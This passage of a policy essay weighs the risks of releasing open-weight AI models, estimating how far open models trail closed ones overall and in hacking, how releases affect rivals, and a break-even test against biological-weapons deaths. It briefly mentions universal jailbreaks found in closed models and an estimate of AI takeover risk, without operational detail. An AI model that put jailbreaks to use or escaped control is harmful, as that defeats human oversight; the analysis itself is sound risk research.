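An average over several models avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap in capability was 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 points.

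A comparison between any two models is much less certain than the average. For example, Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

#### Hacking

Open models have mostly been further behind in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this in July 2026 with two kinds of test. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. Each task tested a specific skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, and each model had five attempts.

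In the other tests, models had to break into simulated networks without help. One was a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

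Two other estimates fall within AISI's range. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which measured how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that models can do, put it at 5.7 months.

The lag is shorter for an attacker with little money, because the open model costs less to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6, which is closed, and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which is open. An attacker could therefore make more than twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 for the same money.

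These figures all describe levels that open models have already reached. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

#### Public and private tests

The lag can look close to zero on a single public test. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 was behind both on another test, which requires turning flaws into working attacks. On Epoch AI's index, which combines several tests, its lag was more than half a year.

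The pattern also appears outside hacking. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The most likely explanation is that open-model developers train towards the public tests, deliberately or not. But part of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run its model through another host, and some hosts serve a slightly faulty version.

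If private tests are closer to real work, the usual four-month estimate of the lag is too low. The measurements also differ on the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking is shrinking, Epoch AI's overall average rose by a month, and the lag on the 17 benchmarks seems to have grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. It seems safest to treat the lag as roughly stable and try several values.

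### From the lag to the time advance

A developer can work out a release's time advance from the lag. Suppose a closed model reaches some level today, and rival open models will reach it in L months. A developer publishes an open model at the same level in d months. Without that release, the level becomes free after L months. With it, the level becomes free after L or d months, whichever is shorter. So:

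time advance = L − d, or zero if d is larger than L

AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare. The time advance is how much the release shortens that window.

Closed laboratories may have reached the level months earlier with models they kept private. This doesn't affect the result, because counting from that earlier date adds the same amount to L and d and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

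The table works out three cases with the overall lag, the hacking lag and the longer lag from private tests.

| Release | d | Overall (L = 4) | Hacking (L = 6 to 7) | Private tests (L = 8 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best closed model, opened at launch | 0 | 4 months | 6 to 7 months | 8 to 10 months |
| The same model, opened two months later | 2 | 2 months | 4 to 5 months | 6 to 8 months |
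| A model six months behind the closed frontier | 6 | None | 0 to 1 month | 2 to 4 months |

Releasing the best closed model as an open model at launch would clearly satisfy the fourth premise, since it would bring dangerous capabilities forward by four to ten months, which is a long time. Waiting two months would halve the advance overall but cut it by only about a third for hacking. Ergo is 175 days behind, which puts it close to the last row of the table.

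This suggests a release schedule for the Manhattan Institute's bargain. If each open version came out seven months after closed models first reached its level, it would advance the open frontier by about zero months on the overall and hacking estimates. But the model would have no lead over its open rivals, so it would have to attract users through price, convenience or trust.

#### Three ways to get the sum wrong

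L and d have to refer to the same skill. A model could be six months behind closed models overall but only three months behind in hacking, because its developer concentrated on code. L − d would then be 4 − 6 overall, which means no advance, but 6.5 − 3 for hacking, an advance of three and a half months.

The lag, L, also has to exclude the developer's own models. Suppose Moonshot wanted to know how much earlier Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose d was 64 days, made its level free. If Moonshot measured L from the open frontier on release day, L would also be 64 days, because its own model set that frontier, and the advance would appear to be zero. But no other open model had matched its overall score by 3 December, when 93 days had passed, so the advance was at least 29 days and still growing.

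Using the average lag can also understate the advance. Suppose rivals are equally likely to release a comparable open model after two months or six, and a developer opens its own after four. The average lag is four months, so the formula gives an advance of zero. But there is an even chance that the release brings that level forward by two months, so the expected advance is one month. Because rivals' release dates vary a lot, a developer should calculate the advance for each plausible date and then average the results.

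### How long each open leader lasted

The displacement plan may need only a release slightly better than the best open model, even for users who always want the leader, and it doesn't require anyone to open the best closed model. The time advance from such a release lasts roughly until the next open model takes the lead, and the 2026 record shows how long that usually took.

| Open leader | Developer | Weights public in 2026 | Time until the next leader |
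|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January | 70 days |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 April | 13 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April | 4 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April | About 53 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Mid-June | About 41 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 27 July | Up to 100 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November | Still leading on 3 December |

The first three models led on Epoch AI's index, and the later ones led mostly on indexes by Artificial Analysis. The two organizations sometimes rank models differently. Z.ai's GLM-5 became the top open model on Artificial Analysis's index in February, as *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes, but Epoch AI scored it 1.6 points below Kimi K2.5.

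Some of these leads were also too small to mean much. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each improved on the previous leader by less than two points, well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 made a much bigger jump, scoring 51 against 44 for the next best open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, according to WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026). The 100 days for Kimi K3 is an upper limit, because GLM-5.3 may have overtaken it before then.

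The lead changed six times in the 281 days from 27 January to 4 November. If an outside developer had published a model just ahead of the leader on a random day in that period, it would have kept the lead for about 35 days on average and 100 at most. So the reply that rival models soon catch up is mostly right about narrow leads. A developer that jumps well ahead, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, can't assume its lead will be that short, because the next model to beat the previous leader may still fall short of the new one.

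The lead in hacking may last longer. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out in June. By October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first. If no other company's model led in between, Z.ai, which makes both models, was ahead for about four months.

### Whether the supply will continue

All seven leaders in the table came from three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. A forecast based on 2026 therefore assumes that these companies will keep developing strong models and releasing them openly.

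Raschka's figures for early December give a rough idea of what would happen if only American laboratories released open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag would therefore be about six months instead of three. If an American laboratory opened a model two months after closed models reached its level, it would make that level openly available about four months sooner than its rivals would, instead of one. The difference would be larger still for Amazon, since Ergo is its own model and its closest rival would be the next best American one.

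#### Company decisions

A company can stop releasing weights for ordinary business reasons, and Alibaba has changed course several times. In 2026 it offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service, then published the weights of its "Max" models again with Qwen 3.8. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks commercial strategy best explains the Qwen 3.6 decision. Alibaba runs a huge cloud business, so it can serve a closed model to many customers and sell them other services.

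The start-ups have stronger reasons to stay open. Webster points out that limited access to chips makes it hard for them to serve many users while training the next model, and that open releases attract investors and staff. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote a Z.ai manager who says that American customers won't accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai has to release open models to enter that market. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 but changed its mind after seeing the attention DeepSeek-R1 received.

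These reasons could weaken. A start-up that gets more chips and well-known customers has less to gain from giving away its best model. ByteDance, which already has a large audience, keeps its Doubao models closed. But Moonshot and Alibaba now also ask outside companies that host their models for a share of the revenue, and if that works, they can afford to keep releasing open models for longer.

Safety concerns can also delay a release. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished its safety work. If other developers do the same with models that are good at hacking, the hacking lag will grow even if the models improve as fast as before.

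#### Beijing

The Chinese government could stop open releases. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, the options included barring public release. Cheung and Wang describe a Chinese law professor's proposal for three levels of control. Developers would only have to register ordinary open models, but frontier models would need a security review. Models relevant to national security would in principle stay closed.

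The rules Beijing proposed in October are much milder. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, according to the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI tools that help find security flaws. But companies that want to open-source restricted AI technology would generally get an automatic licence, and technology that is already public would be exempt.

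DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). As written, the draft should therefore add little to the lag, but it gives officials a step at which they could refuse. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) likewise argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

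Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a ban on open releases, because the government already controls the Chinese internet closely. Officials seem more likely to change their minds if hackers use a Chinese model to cause a disaster, or if someone demonstrates that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen. Even then, they might require safeguards or data filtering instead. They may also feel able to wait, since American laboratories are ahead and will probably run into new dangers first.

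#### Washington

American restrictions could affect who uses Chinese models or how good those models become, but only the second would change the lag. A rule against government agencies buying services built on Kimi would leave the weights available to everyone else, including people who mean harm. Semafor reports that the United States has threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions. Some observers feared that it would respond to allegations of large-scale distillation by adding open-weight developers to the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign firms. By mid-October it had not listed any over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation.

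Limits on chips and distillation could lengthen the lag. Anthropic argues for both, saying that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation helps bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If such limits raised L from four months to eight, an American model opened two months after the closed frontier would make its capability openly available six months sooner instead of two. The better these policies work, the harder it is to defend a strong American open release by saying that Chinese developers would soon have matched it.

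The supply of open models is also more likely to stop for some capabilities than for others. If Webster is right about what would persuade Beijing to act, Chinese developers will probably keep publishing better translators and office assistants, but they are most likely to stop or delay publishing models that could cause a disaster through hacking or biology. For those models, the lags measured in 2026 probably understate how long rivals would take to match a release, and so how much sooner that release would make the capability available.

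## Whether one open release speeds up the next

The formula L − d holds if a release doesn't change when rivals publish. But it may, because rivals can learn from a free model and have to compete with it. If they publish sooner as a result, the release advances the open frontier by more than L − d. If the release leaves them with less money or less reason to build, it may delay later capabilities.

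### One-time and lasting effects

The table extends the toy case, in which a lab releases a model scoring 110 when the best free model scores 100. It shows the best free score under different assumptions about how rivals respond.

| Months after release | No release | Rivals carry on as before | Rivals save a month's work | Rivals speed up to 6 points a month | Rivals slow down to 4.5 points a month |
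|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 115 | 112 | 110 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 125 | 124 | 118 |
| 6 | 130 | 130 | 135 | 136 | 127 |
| 12 | 160 | 160 | 165 | 172 | 154 |

If rivals carry on as before, the release makes the level of 110 freely available two months early, but every higher level still arrives on its old date. If the release also saves rivals a month's work, all higher levels, including dangerous ones, arrive a month early. For example, if novices need a model that scores 120 to carry out some attack, they can do so after three months instead of four.

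A change of pace matters more the longer it lasts. At 6 points a month, the open frontier reaches 130 one month early and 160 two months early. At 4.5 points a month, the release still brings 110 forward by two months, but it delays every higher level, including 160 by about 40 days.

If rivals would have discovered the same technique themselves by the sixth month, the one-month saving ends then. The usual 5 points a month already includes what developers learn from each other's releases, so only what they learn from this release counts.

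### Building on the weights

Other developers often train a published model further. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, against 27,000 built on Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek's models. Those counts include every small adaptation, so they are poor evidence about the frontier.

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, includes several 2026 examples. Fireworks retrained Kimi K3 to reason more briefly, and Nous Research fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Cisco trained an agent based on IBM's Granite to find security flaws, which is closer to what the objection is about, though the model has only a billion parameters. These projects made open models cheaper or more specialised, but none produced a new overall leader. Moonshot did create Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training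 a published model, Kimi K3, but it would have had those weights whether or not it published them.

*Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that a developer with only the weights can't rebuild the model from a different mixture of data or try a different architecture, and may reach a "dead end" if the original developer stops publishing. The weights therefore save the most work for developers who can't train a large model themselves, and those developers are unlikely to lead.

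Further training can still prolong a one-time effect. Suppose in the toy case someone improves the released model from 110 to 113 in a month. Without the release, a free model would have reached 113 after 2.6 months, so it arrives 1.6 months early. But unless someone keeps improving that model, rivals progressing as they would have without the release overtake it, and the difference disappears.

### Copying the design

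Developers can also copy a model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside it) and train their own model from scratch. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, used multi-head latent attention, which greatly reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, Moonshot openly started from DeepSeek's architecture for Kimi K2, enlarged it to a trillion parameters and invented a training method to keep the model stable at that size.

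DeepSeek's later "sparse attention" also spread. It lets a model focus on selected parts of the earlier text instead of all of it, which reduces the computation needed to process long documents. Raschka counted 101 entries in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, of which 24 use latent attention or a close relative and six use DeepSeek's sparse attention. In October and November 2026, Mistral's trillion-parameter model, Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro also adopted the sparse method. The leading open model therefore relies partly on a competitor's published design.

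Moonshot's own designs have spread in the same way. Z.ai and the Korean company Upstage used Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention in models released in the summer of 2026. But Upstage's model came out on 22 July, five days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Moonshot had already described the method in a paper on a smaller model, so Upstage could have used it even if K3 had stayed closed.

#### How much copying saves

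Moonshot estimates that K3's new architecture, together with better data and training, made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. The weights don't include the data or the training recipe, so a rival that copies only the architecture gets only part of that gain, and the size of that part is unknown. Some of the ideas were also older. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* traces Kimi Delta Attention to related work from late 2024, much of it academic.

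Copying also takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Even a developer who understood a new design immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and most open leaders in 2026 lost their lead sooner than that. A lasting effect from a copied design would therefore tend to appear after the original model had lost its lead, when the effect is easy to miss.

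#### Designs that rivals did not know

By the objection's standard, a release is worse if it reveals important advances that rivals did not already know. Anyone with the weights can study the architecture, and the model's outputs may give clues about its training data, but rivals who already know the methods learn little from this.

OpenAI's gpt-oss used grouped-query attention, and 65 of Raschka's 101 entries use methods from the same family, so rivals learned very little from at least that part of its design. A laboratory could reveal much more by opening one of its leading closed models. This is a risk of the Manhattan Institute's bargain, under which laboratories would release open versions of closed models. A laboratory could reduce the risk by building the open version from published methods, but the model might then be less competitive. Secrets also spread when researchers talk or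 change jobs, so a release may only reveal them to rivals a little sooner.

### Training on the outputs

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can spread what a model has learned without anyone copying its design. The provider of a closed model can try to limit this, but developers can generate as many answers from an open-weight model as their computing power allows.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case from 2025. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs and published the results. The scores below, which Epoch AI reproduces, are for AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of science questions.

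| Model | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

None of the student models matched R1, so they did not raise the overall open frontier. But they had much of its reasoning ability and needed far less hardware. R1's release therefore gave people with one GPU better models, though few of them could run R1 itself at home.

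Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it probably explains only some of the saving. Distilled models may also do better on the tests they were trained for than on other tasks.

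Distillation also seems to be losing importance. Lambert argues that models now learn more from their own trial and error than from copying a stronger model's answers. He thinks distillation from American models contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3.

An open model also adds less as a teacher when developers can already learn from a better closed one. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. According to The Next Web (2026), Amodei admits that a provider can often identify the accounts involved only after they have collected a lot of output. If closed laboratories get better at stopping this, a strong open model will be more valuable to followers, because it would supply much of what they could no longer get from Claude or GPT.

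#### Whether followers can keep up

Epoch AI concluded that methods like these probably couldn't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It doesn't expect talent to close the gap either. The richest laboratories pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs, and people move in both directions. Copying helps closed developers too, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that they frequently adopt techniques from open models.

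But a gain shared by all developers still matters to the objection. If a published method made every developer 10% faster, dangerous capabilities would become freely available sooner, even if the gap between open and closed models didn't shrink. Epoch AI's conclusion is evidence that open releases won't let followers overtake the leaders, but it is much weaker evidence that the releases have no lasting effect on the open frontier.

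### Answering competition

A strong open release can also persuade rivals to publish models they would have kept closed. The clearest example is Baidu, which had been committed to closed models but opened ERNIE 4.5 after R1 came out, and named DeepSeek as a reason. Tencent first put DeepSeek's model into its own products, then developed open models itself.

In July 2026 Alibaba announced an open version of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 within days of Kimi K3's launch. Alibaba could not have built a model that large in a few days, so K3 could have influenced only the decision to publish it. Even that is uncertain, because Xi Jinping had publicly committed China to open-source AI in the same week. Alibaba then kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, so any effect on its policy was not permanent.

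It is just as hard to tell whether Chinese releases led American companies to open their models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes some American companies as scrambling to respond to Chinese models. Meta released its large Muse Spark Open in October, according to Patience's *Edition 15* (2026). But Meta was reportedly already planning in April, three months before K3 was released, to eventually open some of its next models.

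R1 is the most likely candidate for a release that permanently sped up open models. The gap to closed models has grown since its release, by the measure in *How far behind are open models?* But Cloutier and colleagues, using different tests, found that open models took 8.5 months to catch the first closed reasoning model and only 4.8 months to catch Claude Opus 4.5. Neither result isolates R1's effect, because closed models were speeding up too. The average time between leading closed releases fell from 120 days to 51 over the same two periods.

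### The argument that free models slow progress

The day after Kimi K3 launched, Dean Ball, who leads a strategy team at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball meant how fast the best models improve, not how fast people adopt AI. If a free competitor quickly matches every new model, investors have less reason to spend billions on the next one. OpenAI would benefit from weaker open competition, but Ball personally supports open models, and Lambert, one of the best-known advocates of open models, agrees with the argument.

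The argument depends on how closed laboratories earn back their costs. In a June essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball says a laboratory can charge high prices for a few months after a release, until competitors catch up and margins fall. Lambert adds that lower margins leave less profit to reinvest and make investors value the company less, so it raises less money. He expects this to slow the development of the most powerful models somewhat, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming some of the world's most valuable companies.

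Open developers copy closed models' methods and distil from those models, so if the closed frontier slows, the open frontier should eventually slow too. A release could then make one capability freely available sooner but delay the more dangerous ones that come after it.

#### Evidence on revenue and investment

Free models seem to put pressure on prices. Patience argues that they limit what closed laboratories can charge even without winning much of the market. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one company calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". But in August, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open models were still far from the norm in companies, many of which were only experimenting with them.

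Closed laboratories also undercut each other. After Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, according to the ifeng article *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026). Open developers have been charging more for their own hosted services. Z.ai raised its prices by 67% to 100% with GLM-5, and Moonshot priced Kimi K3 the same as Claude Sonnet. These higher prices put less pressure on closed laboratories, though other hosts can still sell access to the same open weights for less.

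So far, there is little sign that open models have slowed AI spending. Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues estimate, while open models were catching up quickly. The bank Jefferies warned in July that cheap Chinese models could destroy much of the capital invested in American AI, but Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026) also reports that the big cloud companies were still increasing their spending. These figures can't rule out that spending would have grown even faster without open models.

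Evidence from financial markets is mixed. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term American bond yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical open release and fell by about as much around the typical closed one. One possible explanation is that open releases lead companies to borrow and invest more, perhaps in their own computing. That investment would go toward using AI, so investment in frontier training could still fall. Shares of American technology companies closely tied to AI may have done worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy to be sure.

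If Kimi and DeepSeek have already pushed prices down, one more free model will reduce a closed laboratory's revenue only slightly. So someone who thinks a safe American release would add little to misuse because the capability would be free anyway should also expect the release to do little to slow the frontier.

### Rivals that stopped building

A strong free model might also discourage other open developers, since few customers will pay for a slightly worse alternative. Some developers in China dropped out. 01.AI, a start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training its own large models and switched to DeepSeek's, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*. Baichuan refocused on medicine in April 2025, and Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) described the market as transformed by DeepSeek.

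The timing makes it hard to attribute 01.AI's restructuring to R1 alone. Lee was already explaining the restructuring on 7 January 2025, about two weeks before R1 came out, in KrASIA's interview *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. DeepSeek had released V3 by then, so its open models may still have contributed. But two of China's six leading AI start-ups had cut back their work on training large models during 2024, according to KrASIA's *Two of China’s AI tigers abandon pre-trained models to pursue app-driven growth*. A price war that began in May 2024 is another plausible cause.

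The effect of a release also depends on which developers give up. In March 2025 Lee predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive in China, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). Moonshot and Z.ai were not on his list, but they produced six of the seven models that led the open frontier in 2026. Both used designs that DeepSeek had published. DeepSeek's success may have driven out weaker developers while helping stronger ones.

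There is no comparable evidence that a safe American release would discourage Chinese developers. gpt-oss was popular, but Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing stronger models after its release. The series of subsidised, leading American models that Hedlin proposes could discourage them more by drawing away some of the attention that helps Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff. It could also push them to release better models sooner, as DeepSeek's success seems to have done with Baidu.

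### How the direction could be settled

Nobody knows whether a typical open release speeds up or slows down the ones that follow. Developers reuse each other's designs, which is the best reason to expect some lasting acceleration, but nobody has measured how many weeks this saves. The evidence for a slowdown is weaker, because it consists mostly of pressure on prices, and investment kept rising despite that pressure. Both effects are probably small for a release that uses published methods and trails the closed frontier. Acceleration seems more likely if a laboratory opens a model whose design its rivals didn't know.

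Training records would help settle the question. If a rival fixed its architecture and began its main training run before a release, it can't have copied that release's design, though it could still have used the released model's outputs later. Developers could also disclose which outside models they used to generate training data. Before a major open release, forecasters could record when they expect rivals' next models and how good those models will be, then compare the forecasts with what happens. A consistent pattern over many releases would be much stronger evidence than a single comparison.

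Staged releases offer another test. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing its weights, and Z.ai waited longer with GLM-5.3. If there were more such gaps, and longer ones, researchers could check whether rivals adopt a model's methods after the paper appears, after the hosted service opens, or only after the weights are published. To test Ball's argument, they would need to compare closed laboratories' planned training budgets before and after an unexpectedly strong open release, but the laboratories currently keep those budgets private.

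## Weighing earlier capability against safer defaults

A release that brings a dangerous capability forward by a month could still be worthwhile if it moves enough people away from models that behave worse. The objection's fifth premise is that the harm from the earlier capability would outweigh this benefit. Checking this requires comparing the two in the same units, but researchers have estimated only some of the quantities involved.

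### The break-even condition

Leaving aside any lasting change in the pace of later models, a release does net harm if

**time advance × added harm per month > share displaced × harm avoided per month × months it lasts**

- *Time advance* is counted in months, for a particular dangerous capability.
- *Added harm per month* is the extra harm misusers do in a month when the capability is free, minus the harm defenders prevent with it. Data filtering can lower it.
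- *Share displaced* is the fraction of all use of less safe open models that moves to the new one.
- *Harm avoided per month* is how much less harm there would be each month if all of that use moved.
- *Months it lasts* is how long the people who switched keep using the safer model, up to the point when they would have had an equally safe one anyway.

Suppose a release brings a capability forward by two months and this adds 50 units of harm a month, or 100 units in total. Suppose also that moving all use of less safe models to the released model would prevent 100 units of harm a month. If a tenth of that use moves and stays for a year, the release prevents 0.1 × 100 × 12, or 120 units, slightly more than it adds. If that use stays for only nine months, the release prevents 90 units and does net harm.

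The added harm is easy to overestimate, because some of the crimes would have happened later anyway. Suppose a gang uses the new model to attack a hospital's computers in March, when it would otherwise have used a rival's model to do the same in May. The release adds to the total harm only if the gang uses the extra two months for another attack, or if the hospital would have fixed its systems by May. The added harm is therefore largest where misusers attack repeatedly or defences are improving quickly.

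### An estimate for biological weapons

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year, on average across possible outcomes. In most years nobody would die, but there would be a small added chance of a pandemic that kills millions.

The estimate works out to roughly 8,300 expected deaths a month. The last column below gives the break-even point for a release, measured as the number of deaths a month that safer defaults would prevent if all less safe use moved. It assumes that a fifth of that use actually moves and stays for a year.

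| Time advance | Added expected deaths | Break-even harm avoided per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 8,300 | About 3,500 deaths |
| 3 months | 25,000 | About 10,400 deaths |

If releasing a safe open model does not bring the open frontier forward, any benefit from displacing less safe models is enough to justify the release. If it brings the frontier forward by even one month, the benefit has to be very large, and badly behaved AI agents mostly cause harms such as leaked data and deleted files. Greenblatt valued a life at $1 million to $10 million, with the economic damage of a pandemic in mind. At those values, a one-month advance costs $8 billion to $83 billion, and safer defaults would have to be worth $3.5 billion to $35 billion a month if everyone adopted them.

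The figure of 100,000 is Greenblatt's own estimate, which he called quite uncertain. He thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. COVID killed around 30 million people, so a rise of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. An estimate of 100,000 requires a rise of about 0.33 points, or a deadlier disease. Much depends on how many of the people who want to start a pandemic are even slightly competent, which nobody knows. An early attack that got a lot of attention could also inspire others.

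#### What the estimate is compared with

Greenblatt compared a world with such open models to one in which nobody releases them and closed models have high-quality safeguards. Real closed models have weaker safeguards. He doubted anyone could rule out that several closed models sold without strong protections at the time, including OpenAI's o3, could give substantial help with weapons. The Next Web reports that in 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If amateurs can already get this help from a closed model, an open one adds fewer than 8,300 deaths a month.

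The estimate also applies only to a release that brings this capability forward, which may no longer be possible. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a similar threshold. Open models have mostly followed closed ones within months, so if Opus 4 was that capable, some open model probably was too by early 2026. In that case, a release today wouldn't bring this capability forward at all, and the concern would shift to more dangerous levels, where Greenblatt expected more deaths. The lack of an AI-assisted pandemic so far is only weak evidence against the estimate, which implies roughly a 1 in 300 chance of a COVID-sized one each year.

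Developers sometimes argue that their own release has a time advance of zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new open-weight model, finds that Beam's knowledge of chemistry matches that of other open models and published science. It concludes that the model would not make harmful activity larger, more sophisticated or more accessible. If that is correct, the left-hand side of the condition is zero for chemical weapons, and Beam needs only a small benefit to justify its release. The conclusion covers only chemistry, though, and a developer has to repeat the comparison for each danger.

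#### Why Greenblatt still saw a case for release

Greenblatt thought releases at this level might do more good than harm despite the deaths, because he worried more about AI systems escaping human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models could reduce that risk by letting researchers outside the AI companies retrain a model freely, study its internal workings and use versions that never refuse. They could also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

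Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open access would offset 100,000 deaths if it cut the larger risk by one part in 16,000. That reduction is very small, but the argument is fragile because an equally small increase in the risk would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledged that open models could increase the risk by helping more researchers advance AI's general capabilities.

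A reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. On this view, developers could publish small models with the dangerous biology filtered out and researchers would still get most of the benefit. But some researchers use models with about 70 billion parameters, and better tools may make larger ones practical.

Greenblatt's argument gives little support to the displacement plan in particular. The benefits come from access to the weights, so a badly behaved model of the same ability would provide them too. Like the deaths, they also depend on how much earlier the model is released. If a rival would have released an equal model a month later, safety researchers and misusers both gain one month of access. In the break-even condition, these benefits therefore reduce the added harm per month and leave the displacement side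 unchanged.

Greenblatt did not recommend such releases. He thought a company that made one without an impartial body's agreement would be acting aggressively and unilaterally. He wanted any company that did so to at least filter out virology data and campaign for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. But he advised people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against these releases. He would see less reason to accept the deaths if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models, or if he trusted governments and companies to handle later risks well.

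#### Capability levels that would change the answer

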